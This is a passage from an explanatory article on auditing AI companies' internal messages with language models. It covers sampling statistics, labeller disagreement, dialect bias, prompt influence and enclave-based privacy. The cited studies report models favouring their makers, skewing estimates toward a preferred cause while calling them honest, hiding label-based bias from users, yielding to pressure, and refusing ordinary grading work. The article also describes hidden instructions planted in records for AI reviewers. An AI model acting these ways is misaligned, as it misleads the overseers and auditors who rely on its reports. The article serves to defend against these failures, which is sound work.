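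Another approach doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed averaging the model's labels over all the data and then adding the average difference between human and model labels in a sample that people have also read. Counting a thread as 1 if it has a concern and 0 if it doesn't, the estimate is:

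prevalence = average model label over all threads + average of (human label − model label) in the reference sample

Suppose people read a random sample of 20,000 threads and find 40 concerns, while the model flagged 236 threads in that sample. The model over-counted by 196, or 0.98% of the sample. Subtracting that from the 1.18% of all threads that it flagged gives a corrected estimate of 0.2%.

The result is right on average however bad the model is, but it can be imprecise. If the auditor ignored the model and used only the 40 concerns that people found, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.14% to 0.26%. With the basic prediction-powered method, the interval would be wider, from about 0.06% to 0.34%, because every false alarm in the sample adds noise. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the model's labels a weight estimated from the data, so that a poor model has little effect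 on the result. In this example, the best weight is about 0.15.

Even then, the model reduces human labelling less than one might expect. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, found that the share of human labels a model saves is roughly the square of the correlation between its labels and the truth. In the example that is about 14%, so people would read around 17,000 threads instead of 20,000. With a specificity of 99.9%, the saving would rise to about 58%. An auditor improving the prompt to measure prevalence should therefore usually work on false alarms first, although this could lose some of the rare threads that an investigator wants to find.

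*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions that the guarantee depends on. The threads that people label must come from the same population as the rest, so the auditor should draw them at random rather than choose convenient ones. The model also has to be independent of the reference sample. If the auditor rewrites the prompt after seeing which reference threads the model got wrong, the model will do better on those threads than on the others, and the confidence interval will be too narrow. The auditor should therefore improve the prompt and the codebook on a separate set of threads. The model also needs complete input for every thread. It can't label a thread properly if the key message was a screenshot that the export left out.

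### Reading more of the threads that matter

A simple random sample wastes most of the readers' time, since 499 threads in 500 contain no concern. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, lets the auditor choose some threads more often than others. It requires only that every thread has a known chance of selection and that no thread's chance is zero. In its simplest form, each thread gets a corrected label:

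corrected label = model label + (human label − model label) / chance of selection

Threads that nobody read keep the model's label. Suppose the auditor has people read 18,000 of the 1,976,440 unflagged threads, or about 1 in 110. If a thread they read contains a concern, its corrected label is 110, because it stands for 110 threads. That label makes no sense for a single thread, but the average over all threads is right.

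Now suppose people again read 20,000 threads, including 2,000 of the 23,560 flagged ones. They would find about 306 concerns among the flagged threads and three or four among the unflagged ones. They would estimate a total of about 4,000 concerns, plus or minus 550. A simple random sample of the same size would give 4,000 plus or minus about 1,240, and would need to be five times larger to be just as precise. The model is therefore much more useful for choosing what people read than for adjusting the average afterwards. Pinterest's system uses the same principle. It samples posts more often when they have many views and a high risk score, and gives every other post viewed that day a small chance of selection.

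Auditors need a regression to test, for example, whether managers answer fewer concerns before a launch, and they can use corrected labels there too. Egami and colleagues simulated a regression that used uncorrected labels with 90% accuracy, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. With their correction, the intervals contained it at the intended rate. However, the corrected estimate applies only to threads that people are allowed to read, so it excludes any that the company's lawyers keep from the human readers.

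### The concerns that the model missed

Missing the worst concerns harms an audit more than counting ordinary ones imprecisely. To look for missed concerns, the auditor has people read a random sample of unflagged threads. Suppose they read 3,000 and find no concerns. At 95% confidence, up to 0.1% of the 1,976,440 unflagged threads could still contain concerns, or about 1,980 threads. The model found 3,600 concerns, so the auditor can only conclude, at the same confidence, that the model's sensitivity is at least about 65%. In this example the model missed 400 concerns, and a sample of 3,000 would contain none of them more than half the time.

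Reading more unflagged threads reduces the uncertainty slowly. If people read 18,000 of them and found four concerns, the upper limit on missed concerns would fall to about 1,000 and the lower limit on sensitivity would rise to 78%. Testing the model on a random sample of all threads has the same problem, because a sample of 20,000 would contain only about 40 concerns. If the model flagged 36 of them, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 76% to 97%.

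Lawyers have argued about this for years, because they also have to show that the documents they set aside contain little of relevance. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the profession on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of 2 percentage points. For the hypothetical company, 2% of the unflagged threads would be about 39,500, nearly ten times the number of real concerns. If reviewers found no concerns in the sample, the limit would be tighter, but it would still allow about 2,470 missed concerns. Webber (2012) also warned in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that estimates are least reliable when a set of documents is large and few of them are relevant, as is the case with the unflagged threads.

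Stratified sampling, in which the auditor divides the threads into groups and samples each group separately, can help the auditor find more of the missed concerns. The model could give each thread a score as well as a label, so that the auditor can pick out the threads it nearly flagged. If 320 of the 400 missed concerns are among 40,000 such threads, reading a random 3,000 of them would turn up about 24 concerns, whereas reading 3,000 random unflagged threads would probably turn up one or none. But this does little to set an upper limit on how many concerns the model missed in the other 1.9 million threads.

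The other way is to get a stronger guarantee about a smaller set of threads. Suppose the channels where staff discuss launches and safety tests contain 200,000 unflagged threads. If people read 3,000 of these at random and find no concerns, the model has probably missed at most about 200 in those channels. The auditor could then report a firm limit on missed concerns for the channels where they matter most, and a much weaker limit for the rest of the company. The auditor must define the channels before looking at the results, or it could choose the ones where the model happened to do well.

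The people reading threads shouldn't know which ones the model rejected. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, a professional body for specialists in electronic evidence, notes that reviewers may be biased when they know that someone has already judged all their documents irrelevant. It also lists changes to reviewers' instructions and turnover among reviewers as sources of error. If the auditor changes the definition of a concern in the third month, people should relabel the reference threads from the first two months.

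### When small errors lead to wrong conclusions

Most audit questions are comparisons. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how often language models get comparisons wrong. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, including judging the politeness of online requests and the ideology of party manifestos. Eighteen models, with several prompts for each task, produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses twice, once with human labels and once with model labels. One hypothesis might be that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones.

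The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time and the smallest about 50%. GPT-4o, the best overall, found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o missed it 32% of the time and found one in the opposite direction 4% of the time. Accurate labels did not guarantee correct conclusions. On one task, a model that scored 93% for its labels still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Differences in prompt wording also did little to predict which conclusions would be wrong.

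These percentages probably overstate the risk for an audit in late 2026. The researchers used old models and limited the models' answers to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. They also counted a conclusion as wrong whenever the two tests fell on opposite sides of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so some errors are small shifts in borderline results. But better models don't remove the underlying problem. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) explains that if a model's mistakes are related to the thing under study, the comparison will be biased however small the average error is. For example, people may write more tersely in the week before a launch, and a model that misses terse concerns would then undercount concerns in the weeks that interest the auditor.

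The test results are more worrying if somebody wants a particular answer, as a company that pays its auditor or an auditor hoping for a dramatic finding might. By choosing among the models and prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real one, hide 98% of the real differences, and reverse the direction of 68%.

The simplest protection is to fix the model, prompts and comparisons in writing before seeing the records, and to publish the results from every combination tried. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) suggests going further by committing to run the analysis on the next model to be released, which nobody can try out beforehand. In its test, six of the seven combinations that had produced false results on an existing model did not do so on the new one. Seven is a small sample, but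 the idea would suit a yearly audit.

Human labels protected against false findings better than careful prompting did. With 100 human labels and no model, Baumann and colleagues found false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% for uncorrected model labels. Statistical corrections lowered the rate to about the intended 5%, but they missed many more real differences. An auditor following the advice to rely on 100 human labels would have to use the uneven sampling described above, because 100 random threads from the hypothetical company would probably contain no concerns.

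Newer models still have trouble with ambiguous text. Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) used about 26,000 labels from GPT-5.2, which cost $43, to train a smaller program to detect hostility towards immigrants. This program scored about as well overall as one trained on 3,800 human labels costing $316. But the program trained on GPT-5.2's labels found hostility too often, mostly in discussions where it was hard to distinguish from criticism of policy. In an audit, the equivalent mistake would be to treat an engineer's general grumbling about a launch as a specific safety concern.

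Sarcasm, jargon and very long threads could make the model miss real concerns. "Great, what could possibly go wrong" may be the only objection to a cancelled test, and a reader who doesn't know that Lisbon is a project won't understand "fine if we don't care about Lisbon". The auditor should therefore measure sensitivity separately for each of these kinds of thread. A random sample would contain too few of them, so people would have to collect extra examples. If the model caught 45 of 50 sarcastic concerns, its estimated sensitivity would be 90%, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The auditor must keep these extra threads out of the prevalence estimate, because it didn't select them with a known probability.

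### When trained people disagree

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct, though trained people often disagree. Suppose two readers independently label 10,000 threads and each finds concerns in 20, but only 10 of those threads are the same. They disagree about 20 threads, so their raw agreement is 99.8%. That figure is high mainly because almost every thread is obviously irrelevant.

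Krippendorff's alpha is a statistic that allows for this. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two people who each marked 20 of the 10,000 threads at random would disagree about 40 of them on average. The readers disagree about 20, so alpha is 1 − 20/40, or 0.5. Krippendorff advised researchers to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8.

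The level of agreement in the example is realistic. Both readers marked a third of the threads that at least one of them marked, close to the 32% overlap between the expert and the junior lawyers in the opioid test. Among the tasks that Baumann and colleagues used, alpha was only 0.26 and 0.38 for two sets of online requests that five people had rated for politeness, but ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 for political manifestos. Judging whether a manager's reply really addresses a tester's worry is probably more like judging politeness than judging whether a sentence concerns the economy, though a good codebook should help.

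If we take the first reader's labels in the example as correct, the second reader has a sensitivity of 50%, and a model as good as the second reader would score the same. Matching human performance can therefore be a low standard. *Who Annotates in NLP?*, a study of how researchers report their use of human labellers, describes its best model's agreement with the final human labels as "human-comparable" at an alpha of 0.606.

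High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because people can consistently agree on the wrong thing, as *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) points out. If the auditor trains both readers to accept "great catch, thanks" as a substantive answer, alpha could be close to 1 while the response rate is badly inflated. People who know the work, such as former safety testers, should check some of the threads on which the readers agree.

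Usually, two people label each reference thread separately, and a third settles any disagreements and gives a written reason. Baumann and colleagues instead removed the texts on which people disagreed, which made sense because they wanted a reliable answer to compare the models with. An auditor who did this would make the model look more accurate than it is. The auditor might also discard the most important threads, since people may disagree about how to label a serious objection that a cautious employee has deliberately worded mildly.

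The rule for counting a thread as a concern changes the result more than sampling error does. In the example, prevalence is 0.1%, or 2,000 threads across the company, if both readers must see a concern, and 0.3%, or 6,000 threads, if one reader is enough. The auditor should publish both figures alongside the one reached after the readers' disagreements are settled, and do the same for the response rate. If managers answered 80% of the concerns that both readers recognised but 40% of those that only one recognised, staff may be getting answers mainly when they state their concerns bluntly.

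## Bias in the model and attempts to influence it

If a model works well for one team and badly for another, an error rate averaged over the whole company can hide the difference. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) separates random error, which follows no pattern, from systematic error, which pushes labels in a consistent direction, for example because a model handles a certain style of writing badly.

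Suppose the hypothetical company's 4,000 safety concerns come equally from two teams. People in Team A write things like "the filter fails in Portuguese". People in Team B are more likely to write "it might be worth another look at Portuguese before Friday". The model finds 90% of Team A's concerns and 60% of Team B's. People have already removed the false alarms.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
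| Real concerns | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Concerns the model finds | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Estimate corrected with the average sensitivity (75%) | 2,400 | 1,600 |
| Estimate corrected with each team's own sensitivity | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Team B appears to raise a third fewer concerns. Correcting both counts with the average sensitivity gives the right total for the company but leaves the false gap between the teams.

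The response rate can be wrong too. Suppose half of Team B's concerns are blunt and half are indirect, and the model finds 900 blunt ones and 300 indirect ones. If managers answered 80% of the blunt concerns and 40% of the indirect ones, the true response rate is 60%, but the rate among the concerns the model found is 70%. The audit would understate how worried the team is and overstate how responsive its managers are.

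Random error more often hides real differences. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), a study of programs that guess people's demographic group from their names, explains that when a program mixes up groups, each group's average moves towards the others'. If the reading model often confuses serious concerns with minor ones, and managers neglect the serious ones, the response rates for the two kinds of concern will look closer than they are.

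### Dialect and indirect writing

Most of the research on writing style and bias is about dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 models, the newest of them GPT-4, on texts in African American English and standard American English, using prompts that never mentioned race. The models matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in a hypothetical murder case, chose the death penalty for them more often. When asked openly about African Americans, the models trained on human feedback gave only positive descriptions, so the training had hidden the prejudice without removing it.

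Newer models still have this problem when they label text, which is the reading model's job. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 35 pairs of texts that differed only in dialect. All 19 were less likely to label the African American English version professional, by an average of 77 percentage points. All 19 were also more likely to label it angry, by an average of 15 points, though the difference was statistically significant for only nine of them. The texts were made for the experiment, so the gaps could be smaller in real messages.

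Törnberg also tested the effect of names by changing only the first name in short biographies. The resulting gaps were mostly a few points or less, though the models were 6 points less likely to call people with typically Black names self-disciplined. Replacing employees' names with codes would therefore remove a fairly small bias and leave the much larger one that comes from how people write.

AI companies also hire people from many countries. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) tested ten models on housing judgements and found that they penalised Nigerian Pidgin even more than African American English. The models favoured standard Nigerian English over standard American English when judging tenants, but penalised it in more personal settings such as choosing a roommate. If the direction of a bias can change with the question, an auditor can't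 measure it once and apply the same correction to every category. However, a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences in this test, though two native speakers checked them. Correcting spelling probably wouldn't help, since *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found more bias against dialect than against standard German with artificial errors, on every trait except friendliness.

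In these studies, models judged people's character or tone. With the codebook, the model judges whether somebody described a specific danger, which leaves less room for stereotypes. The model could still mistake a concern for a general complaint if it wrongly read the writer as angry. The gaps look smaller in tasks closer to ordinary labelling. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that models that score other models' answers during training were about 4% less accurate on African American English. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found no reliable difference in a model's error rate between groups in two of its three datasets, but it grouped the people who judged the texts, not those who wrote them.

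Indirect writing may be a bigger problem for an audit than dialect. *JuICE* (2026) tested whether models can spot cultural errors in text from several countries, and found that they were better at noticing surface mistakes than mistakes that take local knowledge to recognise. A model would need similar knowledge of how a team talks to understand that "it might be worth another look" is a serious objection.

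The auditor should also have the model label one thread at a time instead of asking it which of two employees raised the more serious concern. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C., 2026) found that dialect bias was worse when models compared two texts directly.

### Threads that the model refuses to read

Models sometimes refuse to label a text because its subject triggers their safety rules. In Törnberg's test with names, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave usable answers only 70% of the time, which he attributes to safety filters on negative traits. For *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues planned to use Claude Sonnet 5 to grade other models' behaviour, but it refused so often that they replaced it.

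The model is most likely to refuse to assess threads in which testers quote dangerous requests about biology or hacking. Some of the most serious concerns will also be in these threads. If the auditor counts a refusal as "no concern", or leaves it out, the audit will understate the problem in these areas. The auditor should report the number of refusals for each team and pass the refused threads to another model or a person.

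### Models reading text that models wrote

A reading model could favour text that it or a related model wrote. This is separate from favouring the company that made the model. For example, a Claude model might be too generous to a message that Claude drafted for an employee of a rival company.

In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues reported that models which were better at recognising their own news summaries also tended to prefer them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) repeated this experiment and three others with an extra check. A model that has answered a question badly may also be unsure which of two answers is better, and so choose its own bad answer without favouring itself. The researchers therefore replaced the model's own bad answer with an equally bad one from another model, and the models often chose that one too. On average, uncertainty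 explained about 90% of the measured self-preference. One small Google model chose its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, and 22.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction.

There is also evidence that models favour text from related models. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), older open models from four families judged pairs of answers, and no model judged its own text. Each family still supported answers from its own family 3 to 8 percentage points more than the other judges did. A large part of this seems to come from familiarity, because text from related models was easier for the judges to predict.

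The results for newer models are mixed. In *Re-Search* (2026), each of three judges rated its own model family somewhat higher than the other judges did, but one ranked its own family last. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 did not consistently favor their own families when grading technical explanations.

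A model's bias toward text from related models matters most when it reads agent logs and messages that staff draft with AI. For example, a manager could ask an assistant to reply to a tester's warning and send a fluent paragraph that commits nobody to anything. If the auditing model is related to that assistant, it might be slightly more willing to call the reply substantive, though nobody appears to have tested this. Asking whether the reply names a fix, a person and a date should leave less room for the bias than asking whether the reply is good.

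### Whether models go easier on their makers

Finke and Casper (2026) tested this second kind of bias directly in *Corporate Loyalty*. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked questions such as whether the story was fair or whether the company should change its leadership. Other models then scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story. The researchers estimated how much more favourable each company's models were when the story was about their own maker, adjusting for how bad each story was and how favourable each model was to companies in general.

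On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no favouritism, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favouritism. For the four companies whose models did, the newest models tested showed the least. That could be real progress, or the newer models may have been better at detecting that they were being tested.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the user was thinking of investing in another company. GPT models were neutral, and Gemini slightly disfavoured Google.

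Another of their tests is closer to an audit, because the model had to select and summarise evidence. A user with an interesting job had an offer of a duller, better-paid one and asked for research on whether interesting work matters. One well-known paper argues that employees can reshape a dull job. Claude Fable 5 cited it in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summary of the paper was also more favourable to moving when the offer came from Anthropic. An agent investigating Anthropic's records could show a similar bias by quoting the more reassuring messages, even though every quotation would be genuine.

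Labelling with a codebook may be safer. Finke and Casper checked whether the models that scored answers about news stories were biased when a story concerned their own maker. The models knew which company each story was about and scored the answers using a codebook, and the researchers found no sign of favouritism. This is the most reassuring result for an auditor, but scoring an answer about a news story is easier than deciding whether a manager dealt with a warning.

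Hiding the company's name can also reduce bias. Betley and colleagues gave two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, sets of four answers, all written by the same model but labelled as coming from different ones. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the answers labelled "Claude Opus 3" 37% of the time and those labelled "GPT-4o" 26% of the time. On general questions, both agents somewhat favoured their own company's label. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias in both. Telling them to load whatever was appropriate for a fair assessment worked for Claude Code but not for Codex. None of the agents' reports to the user mentioned the labels as a reason for a choice, so an auditor can't rely on a model to disclose this kind of bias.

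Using a competitor's model doesn't avoid the conflict of interest, because an OpenAI model reading Anthropic's records might be too harsh. Finke and Casper's measure doesn't distinguish leniency towards a maker from harshness towards its rivals. In METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI model read the transcripts of OpenAI's agents, so it could have favoured related models, its maker, or both. The investigators checked selected passages, which gave some protection against false claims but less against omissions.

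A company could also change a model on purpose. Finke and Casper cite a 2025 case in which xAI's head of engineering said somebody had altered the standing instructions for the company's model, Grok, to block sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The auditor should therefore control the model's instructions and use a fixed version. Open-weight models make this easier, because the auditor can keep its own copy. A model developed by the auditee could still be biased by its training, so the auditor would need to test it too.

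### Prompts and context that change the answer

An auditor who already suspects a company may write a prompt that biases the model toward confirming the suspicion. "Find cases where managers ignored safety warnings" implies that such cases exist, whereas "apply the codebook to this thread" does not. Baumann and colleagues' experiments showed that choosing among prompts gives someone a lot of freedom to get the result they want, but there is little direct evidence on how far a leading prompt shifts labels on workplace messages.

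A model's answer can depend heavily on the consequences that the prompt attaches to it. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. If the bet had no influence, about half the estimates should have fallen on each side. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about 90% fell on the side that helped the good cause, compared with 58% for GPT-5.6. Claude's reasoning often described the estimate as honest while adjusting it towards that side. An audit prompt should therefore not mention that the findings could delay a dangerous launch or protect whistleblowers, even if they could.

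Models also tend to agree with users who press them. In Slater and colleagues' tests, other models pressed two AI agents to support a bad software change, and graders scored how far the agents gave in, from 1 to 10. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 5.7 or 7.4, depending on which model pressed it, and Grok 4.5 averaged 3.4 or 2.4. If an auditor argues with a model that is reading records until it changes a label, the new label may be less reliable than the original.

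Slater and colleagues' October 2026 study mainly examined how extra context changes an automated audit. They used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a situation to test another model and a third grades what happens. The tests looked for several kinds of bad behaviour, including cheating on impossible coding tasks. When the researchers gave the auditing model real software for inspiration, the average cheating score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of models. When they gave it records of the tested model's past behaviour, the score rose in all four pairings, in one from 1.7 to 6.1.

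Most of that rise came from a short summary that accompanied the records, since the summary alone had nearly the same effect. When the researchers described the cheating differently, the effect of the records disappeared. The two kinds of context also had no consistent effect on the other behaviours tested.

Slater and colleagues audited how models behave, so their result applies only partly to reading staff records. In their tests the auditing model created the situation, so extra context could change the behaviour itself. Staff messages already exist, so context can only change which ones a model opens or how it reads them. The result is therefore most relevant to an agent that follows leads through the archive. If the auditor gives this agent last year's report, which criticised the March launch, the agent may find more problems in the March records just because it searches them more thoroughly.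 The auditor should start some agents without the old report and compare their findings with those of the agents that had it.

### Records written for the model

Employees who know that a model will read their messages can tailor them to it. A manager might learn that replies score better under the codebook if they include a reason, a name and a date, and have an assistant put all three into every reply. The auditor can check whether managers do what their replies promise, and can also look for a sudden change in style. If replies before launches became longer and more uniform in the month the company learned of the audit, its response rate after that month is less trustworthy.

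The auditor can make the model harder to influence by keeping the exact prompts and examples private until the audit is over. They should still be fixed in advance, so the auditor can leave a sealed copy with a third party or publish a digital fingerprint of the text, which lets anyone later confirm that the auditor used the original version. The company should know the broad definitions, because it's reasonable for staff to know what counts as a good answer to a safety concern.

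A more direct way to manipulate the model is to add instructions to a record on how to judge it. In a similar case in academic publishing, the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported in July 2025 that it had found 17 research manuscripts, from 14 institutions, containing hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a favourable review. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who had broken the rules by handing their work to AI. The case shows that people will try this when a model's verdict affects their interests, but not how often it works.

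Such text would be hard to find at an AI company, because the staff write instructions to models all day. Their messages may contain thousands of prompts, including manipulative ones that testers use to check safeguards. The auditor would have to send suspicious passages to a person who can tell a test from an attempt to influence the audit. A real attempt would itself be evidence about the company's culture, or at least about one employee.

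The design of the audit can limit the damage. A model that labels each thread separately and can only return categories from a fixed list may get one thread wrong, but an agent that keeps notes from record to record could copy a false instruction into them and misread everything that follows. The auditor should therefore give agents as few powers as possible and start a new agent for each concern.

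### Changing one thing and running the model again

The auditor can test for many of these biases by changing one feature of the records or the method and checking whether the labels change.

| What the auditor changes | What should stay the same | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the company, its products and its staff | The share of replies labelled as substantive | The model may recognise the company from other details |
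| The style of known concerns, but not their meaning | The share of concerns found | Rewritten messages may not resemble real ones |
| The maker of the reading model | Labels on the same threads | Mistakes that all the models share |
| Hints in the prompt about the expected result | The number of concerns | Assumptions built into the codebook |
| Passages addressed to a model, which the auditor removes | The label on the rest of the thread | Passages that nobody noticed |

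Suppose the auditor takes 1,000 replies from Anthropic's managers and has a Claude model label them twice, once as they are and once with another company's names. The model accepts 60 replies as substantive only under Anthropic's name and 20 only under the other name. Anthropic's net advantage is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because the model might have recognised Anthropic both times. The auditor should also label some unchanged replies twice, since a model can give different answers to the same text.

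To test the effect of style, people could rewrite 200 of Team A's known concerns in Team B's style. If the model found 180 of the originals and 120 of the rewritten versions, style alone would explain a gap as large as the one between the teams. This test can reveal a bias that ordinary human labels miss, because human readers may share the model's prejudices. Törnberg also warns that comparing a model with a small set of human labels is unlikely to reveal effects like those he found.

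A rerun can show that a bias exists, but the auditor needs a separate reference sample for each group to correct the counts. These samples must be fairly large. If the model finds 30 of 50 known concerns from Team B, its sensitivity is 60%, plus or minus 14 percentage points, and the team's true total could be from about 1,600 to 2,600. With 200 known concerns, the range narrows to about 1,800 to 2,300. The known concerns must come from randomly chosen threads, not from the model's flags. Sorting staff by ethnicity or nationality would be intrusive, so the auditor could group threads by team, language and directness instead.

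Using several models from different makers helps if they make different mistakes. If three models each independently miss 10% of the company's 4,000 concerns, only about four will be missed by all three. If they all miss the same indirectly worded concerns, they will still miss 400. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns that models may agree because they had similar training, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Törnberg's 19 models came from nine organisations, and all of them marked down the same dialect.

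The choice of models can also change the result. In Awuni and colleagues' test, changing the mix of model families on the panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel balanced between families. The auditor should therefore choose the models before reading the records and exclude the auditee's own models, at least from the main count. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family of models for evaluation alone, but notes that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias. A person should read every thread on which the models disagree and some of those on which they agree, especially the indirect ones.

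## Protecting company secrets and employees' privacy

An audit of staff messages can do harm even if all its findings are correct. The archive will contain descriptions of unreleased models, unfixed security flaws and customers' data. It will also contain details of employees' illnesses, job searches and opinions of their managers. The auditor has to keep all this confidential and still give outsiders enough detail to judge the findings.

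### The trade-off between transparency and security

Suppose the auditor finds that a director released a model after a tester showed that its filter missed a fifth of the biology requests in Portuguese. If the auditor publishes this, people who want help with a biological weapon learn which language to try. If it publishes only that "a director overruled a concern about a safeguard", readers can't tell whether the concern was serious. Delaying publication until the company has repaired the filter would solve this problem, but a delay would help less with training methods, which competitors may want for years, and not at all with customers' private data.

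Brundage and colleagues argue that public disclosure alone can't give outsiders good reason to trust AI companies, because many relevant details are rightly confidential and take expertise to interpret. They suggest that the company's board, its executives and sometimes a regulator should get the full report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. If the company chooses the redactions, it can remove embarrassing findings along with ones that would be dangerous to publish. The auditor should make the final decision on redactions after hearing the company's objections, and should state how many findings it withheld and why.

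Brundage and colleagues also point out that companies already share sensitive information under strict terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. But those outsiders mostly see selected material, and the audit described here needs the whole archive. A second copy of 20 million messages would be a tempting target for thieves, so it is safer to bring the auditor or its model to the records than to send the records out.

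### Who sees the records, the instructions and the output

There are at least four ways to do this. The company can always read its own messages, so the second column covers only outsiders.

| Arrangement | Outsiders who see the records | Who can see the model's instructions | Who sees the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted auditors on the company's premises | The auditors | The auditors, and the company if they use its computers | The auditors first |
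| The auditor's model on the company's servers | The auditors, for threads they open | The auditors, and probably the company | The auditors, and probably the company |
| A secure enclave | Nobody, unless the output quotes them | The auditors alone, if the enclave can hide part of the code | Whoever the two sides chose beforehand |
| A trusted model with a fixed list of answers | Nobody | Both sides, because they agree on the prompt | Both sides, but only an answer from the list |

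Auditors working on site can open any thread that confuses them and ask someone about it, as METR did at OpenAI. The company has to trust each auditor to keep what they learn confidential, so it will want nondisclosure agreements and some control over who the auditors are. It could use that control to reject tough auditors. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, certify or accredit outside evaluators, which would leave less of the vetting to the company being audited.

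Running the auditor's model on the company's own servers keeps the archive in place and reduces the number of people who read it. But the company's administrators control those servers, so they could read the auditor's private prompts, or see which threads the model flagged and prepare explanations. According to MINT Research, Apollo Research has proposed a similar arrangement for outside tests of partly trained models, in which the developer controls the machines and limits how much data can leave them. That limit protects the company but gives the auditor no matching protection.

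A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides. Its processor contains secret numbers that the manufacturer put there, and the enclave's working memory is encrypted with a key that exists only while the enclave runs. The enclave also produces an attestation, which is a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. Before uploading anything, each side can check that this fingerprint matches the software it approved. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) explains that users still have to trust the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer not to collude, since together they could defeat the protection.

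### A model that can only give agreed answers

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes the last arrangement in the table. Two parties who don't trust each other agree on a model, a prompt, the kind of input and a short list of permitted outputs. The model must keep no memory of what it reads, and the system around it must prevent information from leaving any other way. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores personal data insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database and can answer only "YES" or "NO".

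This would protect secrets very well, but a yes-or-no answer is a poor fit for an audit of safety culture. Suppose the question is whether any manager overruled a safety objection last year. With the error rates in the earlier example, the reading model would wrongly flag nearly 20,000 of the hypothetical company's 2 million threads, so the answer would be "YES" at every company of that size. The permitted output would have to be a rate with a margin of error, and estimating that requires human readers as well as a model.

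Even short answers can reveal a lot if the auditor can ask many questions. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of people who fit a description, so 12 answers can single out one employee among 4,096. An agreement on permitted answers should therefore also limit the number of questions.

Shumailov and colleagues say that the properties they require are only partly achievable so far. The privacy of older cryptographic methods is mathematically proven, whereas the privacy of theirs depends partly on how a model behaves. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) tested that behaviour by running three small open models inside an enclave, giving them documents with details to keep private, and asking questions designed to extract those details. Two models disclosed a protected detail in every answer, and the third did so in 57% of answers. The enclave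 worked as intended in these tests. It stops outsiders from reading its memory but doesn't control what the model writes.

Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model that checked each answer and rewrote any that leaked. In that test, disclosure fell to 5% or less. Checking an answer took 8.6 seconds, and rewriting it took another 29.4. An auditor needs to check only the text that leaves the enclave. At those speeds, checking and rewriting 500 findings one at a time would take a little over five hours, while just checking all 2 million threads would take more than six months.

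### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

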